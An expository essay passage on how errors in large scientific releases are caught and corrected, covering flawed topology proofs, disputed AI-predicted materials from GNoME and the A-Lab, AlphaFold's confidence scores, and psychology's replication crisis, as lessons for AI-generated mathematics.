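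The false theorem did little damage to later work because Simpson's preprint raised enough doubt that other researchers stopped using the theorem. But an outsider could easily have missed those doubts. *Homotopy type theory*, a page on a website of mathematics institutes, describes the conjecture as proved by Kapranov and Voevodsky.

Voevodsky's standing didn't suffer either. He won the Fields Medal in 2002 for other work and stayed at the Institute for Advanced Study until his death in 2017, as Grayson (2018) recounts in *The mathematical work of Vladimir Voevodsky*. He also told the story of the mistake publicly and in detail, which probably made people trust him more.

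The episode helped persuade Voevodsky to champion computer-checked proof, but his change of mind in 2013 came too late to be the cause. He had started looking for a practical proof assistant around 2000, soon after discovering the false lemma in another of his papers. He was planning work far more complicated than the arguments in which mistakes had gone unnoticed for years, and he wondered who would catch any new errors. He said that in his experience, 95 percent of a mathematician's work was self-verification.

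Voevodsky found no practical software for checking proofs, and most mathematicians treated the subject as almost forbidden. Simpson was one of the few who persisted with it. Voevodsky then developed Univalent Foundations, a new basis for mathematics that is better suited to computers, and first presented it publicly in 2009. By 2014 he was using a proof assistant for his own mathematics and no longer had to worry about how to convince others that his arguments were correct. The new foundations also use the idea behind the flawed paper, in reverse.

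### Biss's paper in the *Annals*

In 2003 Daniel Biss published two papers with the same mistake, one in the *Annals of Mathematics* and one in *Advances in Mathematics*. Both were about spaces called Grassmannians. All the straight lines through one point of a plane form such a space. It is a circle, because a line turned through 180 degrees comes back to where it started. Other Grassmannians consist of lines, planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts in larger spaces. Biss claimed that certain finite models, which keep much less information, have the same essential shape as the Grassmannians.

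A key step was to show that a certain space is *contractible*, meaning it can shrink to a point without tearing. Biss covered the space with two simpler pieces and concluded from their properties that the whole was contractible. Mnëv (2007), in *On D.K. Biss' papers*, pointed out that the same reasoning would imply that a circle is contractible, which is false.

A circle shows why. With one point removed, it can shrink to a point. So can a short arc that has the missing point as one of its ends and includes it, and so can the overlap between the two pieces. Together the pieces cover the whole circle, which can't shrink to a point because of the hole in the middle. Biss's argument would have been valid if neither piece had included its own ends, but then the pieces would have overlapped in two separate places and the argument wouldn't have applied.

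Mnëv wrote that the mistake "looks almost like a typo" but destroys the main theorems of both papers. He saw no way to save them in their strongest form, although he thought an infinite-dimensional version might well be true. He mentioned no later theorem that failed as a result.

Experts had been discussing the problem in private since at least April 2006. Mnëv made it public in September 2007 because four years had passed without a correction, and called this his "very unfortunate duty". Biss's one-page *Erratum to “The homotopy type of the matroid Grassmannian”* (2009) appeared in the *Annals*, one of the world's leading journals, six years after the theorem was published there and at least three years after some specialists knew that its proof was wrong. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, also points to an erratum for the paper in *Advances*.

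Journals use the word "erratum" both for a wrong constant and for the loss of a main theorem, so the word alone doesn't show whether an error was repairable or fatal. A reader who sees it may expect a minor error even when the paper has lost its main theorem.

The erratum gives Biss's address as a post-office box in Evanston, Illinois, instead of a university. He had moved into politics and later became the city's mayor, so his case is weak evidence of how much such an error harms someone who stays in mathematics.

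### Why one field lost its credibility

Biss's error was fatal but easy to contain. Mnëv could name the page and line where the proof failed, and any topologist could check the circle example in a few minutes. De Toffoli and Fontanari think that healthy fields generally work like this. They borrow the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's principle that mathematicians should be able to use a counterexample to a theorem to find the bad step in its proof. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem was also wrong, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. But nobody defended it once Percy Heawood showed which cases Kempe had missed.

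Simpson couldn't point to a wrong step in the proof, and the disagreement lasted fifteen years. But it concerned only one theorem, and topologists who had heard about the dispute knew to avoid it.

The Italians had a more general problem. De Toffoli and Fontanari argue that the Italians' standard for accepting a proof no longer ensured that it could withstand detailed checking. Finding the gap in one proof of the Fundamental Theorem did little good, because the next proof came from people with the same habits. Severi's authority also discouraged the criticism that might have changed those habits. A reader who learned of one mistake had good reason to doubt all their other results.

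The Italian school might have lost its credibility even if only a small share of its theorems had been false. Nobody knows the actual share, and the theorem at the centre of the worst dispute was true and had a valid proof from 1910. But outsiders had no reliable way to tell which theorems were correct until Zariski, Weil and their successors had redone much of the work. This is the strongest historical evidence for the worry about a large AI release in which one result in ten is wrong. The comparison is limited because the Italians' habits went largely unchecked for decades, while anyone can start testing AI manuscripts on the day they are released.

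### Correcting a proof that no author understands

Human authors helped to correct some of these errors and delayed the correction of others. Voevodsky understood his false lemma well enough to replace it with a weaker one that served the same purpose. But he and Kapranov also used their knowledge of their 1991 argument to convince themselves that a valid objection was wrong. An AI company is unlikely to be so attached to a particular argument. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them.

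Withdrawal can work well without an author who understands the proof, as long as the company keeps responding to reports. Someone only has to follow the objection, which may be as short as Mnëv's. Repairing a manuscript is harder because someone has to judge a new argument. The company can ask a model to write the repair and prove it in Lean, but a person still has to check that the repaired theorem is the one other papers need.

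Errata have a similar problem. A useful erratum shows readers how much of the paper still holds, and authors often know this from years of working with the result. A model could search for everything that depends on a failed lemma, perhaps more thoroughly than any author would, but it is less clear who would vouch for what it found.

Retraction doesn't work for manuscripts that a company publishes itself, because no editor can overrule the company if it refuses to withdraw them. An independent repository could give its editors that power.

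Public lists of errors look more promising. Castillo-Ramirez would like every paper to have a linked public record of the mistakes readers have reported, showing whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. He points out that checking a specific counterexample takes a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Such a record doesn't need an author's cooperation, but it would work less well for complaints that a step is unclear, because nobody could explain what the step was supposed to mean.

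Word of mouth is likely to fail completely. It depends on a group of specialists who have read the paper and talk to one another, and many manuscripts in a large release may never have such a group. AI systems that learn mathematics from published text also miss what experts say in private, so they could keep building on a theorem that every specialist knows to avoid.

Computer checking would have helped most in the dispute between Simpson and Voevodsky. If either of them could have put his argument into Lean, they could have settled in 1998 which paper was wrong. But De Toffoli and Fontanari warn that formalization can't end every dispute, because people may disagree about whether the formal version is still the same argument. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix objected to one lemma in 2018,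 and Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his work and simplified it unfaithfully. If nobody understands an AI-generated manuscript, no author can reply that critics have misunderstood it, so critics can judge the proof only as written.

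## AI-predicted materials: a large release that was challenged

Chemists faced a much larger AI release three years before OpenAI's. On 29 November 2023, Google DeepMind announced in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) that its AI tool GNoME had found "2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable materials". The same day, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted. Within months, other chemists argued that the A-Lab had made nothing new and that GNoME's crystals were mostly variations on known ones.

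### What "stable" meant

A crystal is stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. Suppose the pure elements A and B have zero energy, and the compound AB has an energy of −1 per atom. Someone predicts a new compound, A₃B, with an energy of −0.55 per atom. The four atoms in A₃B could instead form two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, but that averages −0.5, which is higher, so A₃B is stable. If someone then predicts A₂B at −0.8 per atom, the four atoms could form one atom of A and one unit of A₂B, which averages −0.6, so A₃B is no longer stable.

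This is why GNoME had two headline numbers. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that 2.2 million of the predicted crystals were stable when compared with the materials in earlier databases, but only 381,000 remained stable when they were also compared with one another. More than four fifths of the "new crystals" in the announcement were therefore not stable by the paper's own final test. Crystals that are not stable in this sense can still exist, as diamond does, but they are less likely to.

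GNoME generated many of its candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated their energies. Researchers then ran a slower calculation based on quantum physics on the promising ones and used the results to retrain the network. "Stable" therefore meant stable according to this calculation, which assumes a temperature of absolute zero.

Merchant and colleagues checked the results in two ways. Under a more accurate calculation, 84 percent of the crystals with two or three elements were still stable. They also found that 736 of the predicted structures matched crystals that experimenters had made independently. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so the share that matched, 0.2 percent of the 381,000 predictions, doesn't measure how often the predictions were right.

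### What "made" meant

The A-Lab team took its targets from the Materials Project, an older public database of calculated crystals, and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. The experiment therefore did not test a random sample of GNoME's predictions.

In the lab described by Szymanski and colleagues, robots mixed powders, heated them, ground up the product and X-rayed it. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. AI models compared each pattern with those of known and predicted crystals, and a program then adjusted a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fitted the measured one. The lab tried new recipes until the target material made up more than half of the product or there were no recipes left to try. It tested 353 recipes in 17 days.

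### Atoms that share positions

In table salt, sodium and chlorine atoms alternate. If you replace some of the sodium with potassium, the potassium atoms usually scatter at random among the sodium positions. Chemists call this *disorder*. The standard energy calculation can't represent this because it requires a specific atom in every position, so databases of calculated crystals list ordered versions instead. Many of these ordered versions would not form at the temperatures where chemists make most of these compounds.

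Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data with this in mind. One product was Mg₃NiO₄, which the A-Lab made with some human help. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel had separate positions, which should have produced an extra peak near 21 degrees, but the data showed no such peak. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also pointed to a random blend, of a kind chemists had studied for years. The unit measures 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so a three-to-one blend should measure about 4.203 (0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172). The value in the A-Lab's own file was 4.203.

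Another five products were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues write that people have lost and rediscovered it many times since, and they count A-Lab's work as the latest rediscovery. Chemists had described the disordered versions of all five products in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 syntheses that they counted as the A-Lab's full successes:

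| Problem | Syntheses affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The model fits the X-ray data very badly | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis is not the predicted one | 8 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

"Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis" concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The X-ray data had to be reconstructed from published graphs, and the paper didn't claim that its fits were definitive. But its conclusion didn't require identifying every product exactly, because an X-ray pattern that known compounds explain equally well is not evidence for a new one.

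### Whether GNoME's crystals were new or useful

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of GNoME crystals that were at once new, believable and useful. They picked ten entries at random from the 384,870 in the list of stable structures and matched each one to a known structure.

Ten entries is a small sample. Merchant and colleagues reported 45,500 new structure types. If each type appeared once, about 12 percent of the entries would have a new structure, and a random sample of ten would contain only known structures more than a quarter of the time. A known structure with different elements in it can also be a new compound.

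Cheetham and Seshadri had better evidence from the list as a whole. Its four most common symmetry types, which together account for about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1 percent. Artificial ordering would explain this, because sorting interchangeable atoms into separate positions destroys symmetry. Many entries, for instance, gave separate positions to rare-earth metals so chemically alike that they would almost certainly mix.

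About 18,000 entries were useless because they contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in tiny amounts. Another 23,500 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, these entries make up 11 percent of the list, but anyone can filter them out by formula. Disorder is harder to screen for, because the entries Cheetham and Seshadri examined gave a composition, a symmetry type, atomic positions and an energy, but did not indicate that the atoms might mix.

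They found the overall compositions credible, thought the underlying method was sound, and expected the list to contain some new compounds.

### The replies and the correction

DeepMind told The Register that it stood by "all claims" in the GNoME paper, according to Silicon Republic. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, published extra data in December 2023 to show that the lab had made the compounds. He conceded that a human could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, thought the approach deserved a prominent publication but that a knowledgeable human was still needed to identify what the lab had made.

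*Nature* published an *Author Correction* in January 2026, more than two years after the paper. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and they changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, and re-analysed the other 40 successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, so the official result is now 36 of 57.

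Four of 40 happens to be ten percent, but according to Leeman and colleagues' analysis, every claim of a new material was wrong. The figures differ so much because the two groups counted different things. The corrected paper still counts a synthesis as successful if the product is a disordered version of the target, so the A-Lab could have made its target 36 times without discovering a new material.

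The correction left part of the paper unchanged. The copy in PubMed Central, a free archive, has the new title and abstract, but a summary further down still says that the A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds".

### What happened to the predictions

Researchers have kept using GNoME's list. By late 2025 the GNoME paper had around 1,000 citations, though some are from critics. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) reports 554,054 predicted structures that are stable or very nearly so, and uses machine learning to pick out those that chemists could probably make. It found seventeen that experimenters had recently made. Nobody seems to have published a newer total than the 736 matches of 2023.

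*Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (2025), a Chemical & Engineering News article, reported calls for the GNoME paper's retraction. Vitaliy Kurlin, a mathematician at the University of Liverpool, and his colleagues had found that more than 10 percent of the stable crystals might be near duplicates of existing ones. They also found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates within GNoME's database. These affect well under 1 percent of the list, but they are hard to excuse because a computer can search for them before publication.

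Later work has mostly supported the complaint about disorder. Song, Law and Cheng (2026), in *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis*, also trace GNoME's excess of low-symmetry crystals to artificial ordering. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) could automatically link only 0.73 percent of a large sample of GNoME's stable structures to known disordered families. But it attributes the low figure to gaps in the records of known compounds, and cites predictions that most of GNoME's structures are prone to disorder. If those predictions are right, the share of entries that describe the wrong arrangement of atoms is far above ten percent.

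The same problem has come up with a newer AI system. Microsoft's MatterGen predicted an ordered compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but chemists who tried to make it got a disordered one, as Juelsholt (2025) recounts in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*. There is little sign that the critics have changed their minds. Leslie Schoop, who helped lead the critique of the A-Lab, co-wrote *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* with Kurlin and others (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Their view has also become fairly standard advice. The review *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) warns against automatically counting an ordered prediction as a new material if it is related to a known disordered one.

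### Testing a material and checking a proof

The A-Lab worked through 57 targets in 17 days, or about seven hours of continuous operation for each, close to the eight to ten hours that Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated for refereeing a paper. At that rate, one A-Lab would need about 310 years to try all 381,000 of GNoME's stable predictions, while one person could referee the 419 or so OpenAI manuscripts without Lean proofs in about two years. The A-Lab had also chosen targets with readily available ingredients. Without robots, the work can take much longer. In Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*, Ceder said that chemists sometimes make a material within two weeks, and "sometimes six months in the lab and you're nowhere."

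The question may still be open after those six months. The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets, and the team blamed slow reactions for 11 of them. When people reground the powders and heated them to higher temperatures, two of the missing compounds formed. A failed synthesis may only mean that the recipe was bad, whereas a referee who finds a fatal error has shown that the proof fails.

A successful synthesis can be just as hard to interpret, because someone has to identify the product, and chemists disagreed about the A-Lab's products for two years. Chemists have no equivalent of Lean's kernel to settle such a dispute. Even a confirmed prediction is only a start, because most new compounds have no obvious use. Helix (2026), a science magazine from Northwestern University, describes a team that screened an AI's predictions, chose six compounds to make and reported one new crystal.

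Finding the faults took much less work than testing the materials. Leeman and colleagues did not need to synthesize anything, and they submitted their critique two months after the A-Lab paper appeared. Software can also do some of this screening. Song and colleagues' rules reject 84 percent of structures that are hard to make, but they also reject 19 percent of crystals that exist. A chemist with 381,000 candidates can accept losing some good ones, but a similar error rate would be too high for a mathematics referee, who would be rejecting about a fifth of all correct proofs.

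### What damaged credibility most

The share of wrong entries probably mattered least. Using a more accurate calculation, DeepMind found that 16 percent of the simpler crystals were not stable, but Cheetham and Seshadri don't mention this. About 10 percent of comparable entries in the Materials Project fail the same check, and chemists still use that database.

The systematic fault did more harm, especially to the A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues showed that the lab's analysis couldn't reliably tell a new ordered compound from a known disordered one, which gave readers reason to doubt every success that depended on that distinction. If the errors had been scattered, readers could have accepted most of the results with slightly less confidence.

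Even so, the headline claims seem to have damaged trust the most. The Materials Project has the same systematic fault, since it also lists only ordered structures. But it marks crystals that nobody has made as "theoretical", while DeepMind announced discoveries, as OpenAI's staff later did with the Erdős problems. Cheetham and Seshadri objected at length to the claim of "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". They said the paper contained a list of proposed compounds and no new materials. If DeepMind had called it that, Cheetham and Seshadri's ten matches would have been useful advice on how to improve the list. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Materials Project also contains many crystals that people have made, and nobody has surveyed chemists about why they trust one list more than the other.

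## AI-predicted protein structures: errors that users accept

Biologists work every day with an AI release far larger than GNoME's, and they know that many of its entries are partly wrong. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which Google DeepMind runs with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), offers more than 260 million free predictions. More than 4.5 million people have used the website, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* by Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025).

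A protein's function depends heavily on its shape, but finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive. For most proteins, nobody has done it, so a biologist has to choose between an imperfect prediction and no structure.

### What the two scores mean

AlphaFold gives each residue, or amino acid in a protein chain, a score from 0 to 100. This score, the pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test), estimates how well the distances around the residue would match an experimental structure. The underlying calculation, which *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains, averages the shares of distances that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (Å). Suppose a residue has ten neighbours, and the prediction gets six distances right to within 0.5 Å, eight to within 1 Å, nine to within 2 Å and all ten to within 4 Å. The average of 60, 80,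 90 and 100 is 82.5. This calculation requires the real structure, so AlphaFold estimates the result when the structure is unknown.

A score above 90 usually means that the chain's backbone and its side chains (the groups of atoms that stick out from it) are accurate, according to EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right but some side chains are out of place. A score below 50 means that either this part of the protein has no fixed shape in nature or AlphaFold had too little information to predict it.

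Many proteins consist of several compact units called domains, and a prediction can get every domain right but arrange them wrongly. The *predicted aligned error* (PAE) helps users detect this. It is the expected distance between residue X's predicted and real positions when the two structures are aligned at residue Y. PAE ranges from 0 to 35 Å, and UCSF RBVI's *AlphaFold Error Estimates* treats the relative position of two domains as reliable when the values between them are below 5 Å.

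EMBL-EBI's *PAE* gives the example of a human protein, mediator of DNA damage checkpoint protein 1, whose two domains look close together in the database's picture. Their placement relative to each other is essentially random, so the picture is not evidence that they touch, though a biologist might conclude that they do. The picture's colours show the pLDDT, from dark blue for very high to orange for very low. From these the biologist can see which stretches of each domain to trust, but not whether to trust the position of one domain relative to the other. That information is in the PAE plot, a square grid with the residues along both sides. The expected errors are large in the cells that pair a residue in one domain with a residue in the other.

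High confidence scores can also mislead users. AlphaFold predicts a spiral shape for the protein 4E-BP2 with high confidence, but in nature 4E-BP2 takes that shape only when attached to another protein. Conversely, Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* describes a slime mould protein that looked shapeless until researchers modelled two copies together and found that they intertwine.

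### Ten percent of the most confident residues

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with X-ray data. Crystallographers X-ray a protein crystal, compute a map of where its electrons are, fit a model of the atoms into the map, and deposit the model in a public archive. If a prediction disagrees with a deposited model, either could be wrong, so the team computed new maps without using the deposited models. They started with 215 structures from a six-month period and kept the 102 with the best maps for most of the analysis. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the deposited models.

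They also measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its position in the deposited model:

| pLDDT | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The ten percent is therefore a share of the highest-scoring residues, not of proteins. For scale, the central carbon atoms of neighbouring residues are about 3.8 Å apart. The errors are clustered, because a misplaced domain puts all its residues in the wrong position.

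Some of the ten percent may reflect the flexibility of proteins rather than errors by AlphaFold. When the same protein forms two different kinds of crystal, about 5 percent of its residues move by more than 2 Å. But Terwilliger and colleagues concluded that flexibility did not fully explain the errors in the predictions. Among residues that scored at least 70, about 7 percent of the side chains were clearly incompatible with the X-ray data, compared with 2 percent between the two kinds of crystal.

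AlphaFold was no more accurate on the residues that biologists care about most. The publications describing the 102 structures mentioned 733 residues by name, and AlphaFold's predictions for 53 of them (again 7 percent) contradicted the data.

The sample was also easier than usual, with 86 percent of its residues scoring above 90, compared with only 36 percent in human proteins. A typical human protein will therefore have more errors, although lower scores will flag many of them.

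A pLDDT score estimates how accurate a prediction is, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90 percent chance of being right. The estimate is fairly good. DeepMind found that it was too high about as often as too low, and that its correlation with the true accuracy was 0.76.

### Later tests of the scores

Researchers have since found more cases where the scores fail. Sarti and Cazals (2026), in *Fold or flop*, built a separate score based on how tightly a protein's residues pack together. In 3,711 of 23,393 predicted structures of human proteins, or about 16 percent, at least a tenth of the residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more but looked physically implausible on the new score. Most of these residues were in long, bent spirals. The 16 percent figure measures disagreement between the two scores, not proven errors, because Sarti and Cazals had no reliable way to measure how often their own score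 is right.

The pLDDT can also be too low. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* describes low-scoring regions that AlphaFold predicted mostly correctly. Experimental structures of such regions are rare, so it's hard to tell how common these correct predictions are.

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested a newer version, AlphaFold 3, on 200 proteins. They replaced up to 70 percent of the residues with ones chosen to disrupt the structure. With a fifth of the residues replaced, the average confidence score was still 0.62, just above the usual threshold of 0.6. They didn't make the altered proteins, so they couldn't count how many predictions were wrong. They also tested 15 proteins that experiments had shown to change shape after particular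 mutations, and AlphaFold 3 mostly kept predicting the original shape. Its confidence scores may therefore be much less reliable for artificial proteins than for natural ones.

The AlphaFold Database has also had errors because its predictions used protein sequences from April 2021, which biologists kept correcting. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) found in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* that 631 of the 20,504 human entries no longer matched the current sequences by mid-2025. One was a zinc transporter whose corrected sequence has about 50 extra residues, which changes the predicted structure considerably. The database has since been updated, and in October 2026 Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI added links from individual residues to publications with experimental evidence about them.

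The database now also includes pairs of proteins that bind to each other. Han, Tsenkov and colleagues, in *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, predicted about 31 million pairs and released 1.75 million as "high-confidence", all of them pairs of identical proteins. They chose the main cutoff by testing it on proteins whose structures were already known. In that test, about 14 percent of the proteins that passed were not pairs. That is higher than the ten percent error rate imagined for OpenAI's release, although two further filters may have removed some of the mistakes. The website sorts the released pairs into three confidence levels and carries a warning to treat the 342,738 in the lowest with caution.

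Another 56,956 pairs, each of two different proteins, passed the filters. Han and colleagues called these only "tentatively" high-confidence, because they had set the cutoff using pairs of identical proteins and it seemed to favour pairs whose proteins were nearly identical.

### Whether mathematics meets the same conditions

Biologists can tolerate these errors partly because each part of a prediction has its own confidence score. OpenAI's unformalized manuscripts came with no such scores. A partly formalized proof could show where the doubt lies even better than AlphaFold does, because each `sorry` in the Lean code marks a missing step. But knowing which part is doubtful helps a mathematician less, because one wrong step can leave the whole theorem unproved, while a biologist who studies one end of a protein may be unaffected by an error at the other.

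It also helps that biologists can test a prediction, although the tests are often expensive. Han and colleagues say that determining the structures of all protein interactions by experiment is infeasible. But many crystallographers were going to do an experiment anyway, and a prediction makes it easier. X-ray measurements lose some of the information needed to compute the electron density map, and a crystallographer can recover it by starting from a model that closely resembles the real protein. Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool report in *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) that AlphaFold's predictions have worked as starting models where every model based on known structures had failed. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a tool that automates the process.

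A wrong starting model doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong result. When Terwilliger and colleagues used AlphaFold's prediction to compute the map for one protein, the map still showed that several predicted side chains were in the wrong place.

Tests in mathematics are more conclusive, but checking a long proof is usually extra work that the reader would not otherwise do.

Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating AlphaFold's predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". This advice is harder to apply in mathematics, where people usually have the hypothesis already. Before AlphaFold, a biologist might have had no idea what a protein looked like, so even an unreliable prediction could suggest new experiments. But many mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis without a proof, so a doubtful proof would have given them little new reason to believe it. An unchecked manuscript is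 more useful as a hypothesis when its answer is unexpected or its method is new.

Mathematicians often state an unproved assumption openly, in theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they could do the same with an unchecked AI result. Sun wrote that OpenAI had proved its theorem on Hilbert's tenth problem, but a conditional wording would have been safer.

The last condition is that errors stay local, which they don't always do in biology. Tsitsa and colleagues warn that other databases built on the old predictions will still be out of date. Feldman and colleagues note that tools for designing new proteins now use AlphaFold as a component, so they may have its faults too. Work that builds on these predictions usually ends in a laboratory, where a badly designed protein fails to work, but proofs that build on one another may never be tested that way.

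### A probability for every proof

A company could still try to imitate AlphaFold's confidence scores by giving each unformalized proof a probability of being correct. The probabilities would be *calibrated* if about 90 percent of the proofs rated 90 percent were correct, and likewise for every other rating.

Suppose again that 72 of the 419 or so OpenAI manuscripts without Lean proofs are wrong. A company might give 300 of them a 97 percent chance of being correct and the other 119 a 47 percent chance. If these ratings are calibrated, about 9 of the first group and 63 of the second are wrong, still 72 in total. In the earlier example, where a manuscript took ten hours to study and saved twelve if it was correct, sensible readers ignored all 419. With the ratings, the expected saving is 5.6 hours for a manuscript in the second group but 11.6 hours for one in the first, so those 300 are worth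 studying.

Besides being calibrated, the ratings have to separate good proofs from bad ones, which ProofCouncil's AI critics couldn't always do. If a company rated all 419 manuscripts at 83 percent, its ratings would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

Calibrating the ratings would also require many proofs whose correctness is already known. AlphaFold learned to estimate its accuracy from experimental structures, and Terwilliger and colleagues could test those estimates against other structures. A company could have its model rate each proof before trying to formalize it, then compare the ratings with the outcomes. But a proof may be correct even if the attempt to formalize it fails, and the proofs that are easiest to formalize may also be the most reliable. Han and colleagues' caution about pairs of different proteins also applies here, because ratings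 that work for one kind of proof may not work for another.

Referees could check a random sample instead, but it would need to be large. If 3 percent of the 300 highly rated manuscripts are wrong, a sample of 29 will contain at least one wrong manuscript more than half the time. This would also happen often if 10 percent were wrong, so referees could not reliably use a sample that small to distinguish an accurate rating from an inflated one.

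A more basic objection is that a proof can't be approximately true. Terwilliger and colleagues note that an error of about 1 Å may hardly matter to someone comparing distantly related proteins but could ruin a study of how a drug fits into a protein. A proof with a fatal error doesn't prove the theorem for anyone. But a rating of 97 percent would estimate the chance that a proof is entirely correct, whereas pLDDT estimates how accurate a structure is. Mathematicians already make rough judgements of that kind about proofs when they decide whose papers to read closely. The rating could help them decide what to read or formalize first, but it couldn't turn a result that is probably proved into a theorem they can cite as established.

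Even if readers used the ratings only to choose what to read, the ratings would be hard to maintain once results depended on one another. When someone finds an error in a lemma, the rating of every proof that uses it should fall immediately. The AlphaFold database took about four years to catch up with corrections to its protein sequences. A similar delay in a mathematical repository would leave high ratings on proofs that rely on lemmas with known errors.

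## Psychology's failed replications and public trust

AlphaFold's users knew from the start that some of its predictions would be wrong, but psychologists had much less warning about their own results. In August 2015, 270 researchers reported that they had repeated 100 published psychology studies and that, on most measures, more than half of the results had not held up. Other psychologists then ran experiments on how people react to such news. The experiments did not concern mathematics, but they show what can happen to trust when a field's failure rate becomes public.

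### Repeating 100 studies

The Open Science Collaboration took the studies for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. Coordinators offered volunteer teams small batches of articles, beginning with the first ones published that year, so that nobody could search the journals for easy targets. A team normally repeated the last experiment in an article and tested one key result. The original authors could criticise the plan beforehand. The sample wasn't fully random, because often no team took on studies that needed monkeys or brain scanners.

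Psychologists usually call a result *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported a significant result. The replications had an average chance of 92 percent of detecting an effect of the reported size, according to *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*. If all the original results had been accurate, about 89 of the replications should have been significant, but only 36 percent were.

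The Open Science Collaboration also used other measures of success:

| What counts as a successful replication | Share |
|---|---|
| The new result is statistically significant | 36% |
| The team that repeated the study judges that it replicated | 39% |
| The original effect lies within the range that the new data support (the 95% confidence interval) | 47% |
| The old and new data together give a significant result | 68% |

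The last measure is generous because it assumes that the original results were unbiased. Journals prefer striking findings, so published effects tend to be exaggerated. On average, the effects in the replications were half as large as in the original studies.

None of these figures is an error rate in the sense used for proofs. A replication can fail because the original effect never existed, because it exists only in certain groups of people, or because the second team was unlucky.

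### The dispute over the result

About six months later, Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* that the same data were consistent with psychology being highly reproducible. They complained that many of the replications weren't faithful to the original studies. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

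To estimate how many failures such differences would cause, they used data from another project, in which 36 laboratories had tried to repeat the same 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result as the original and checked whether the other laboratories' results fell within its confidence interval. Only 65.5 percent did. On this basis, about 34 of the 100 replications would have failed even if every original finding had been true.

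They also argued that repeating each study only once was a weak test. When the 36 laboratories pooled their data, 85 percent of the original studies replicated, but only 34 percent of the individual laboratories' results fell within the original study's confidence interval.

That 34 percent isn't directly comparable with the 47 percent in the table, though, because Gilbert and colleagues checked whether the new estimate fell within the original study's interval, while the Open Science Collaboration checked whether the original estimate fell within the replication's interval. These tests can give different results. Suppose a small original study puts an effect at 0.4, give or take 0.3, and a larger replication puts it at 0.2, give or take 0.1. The new estimate falls within the original range (0.1 to 0.7), but the original estimate falls outside the new one (0.1 to 0.3).

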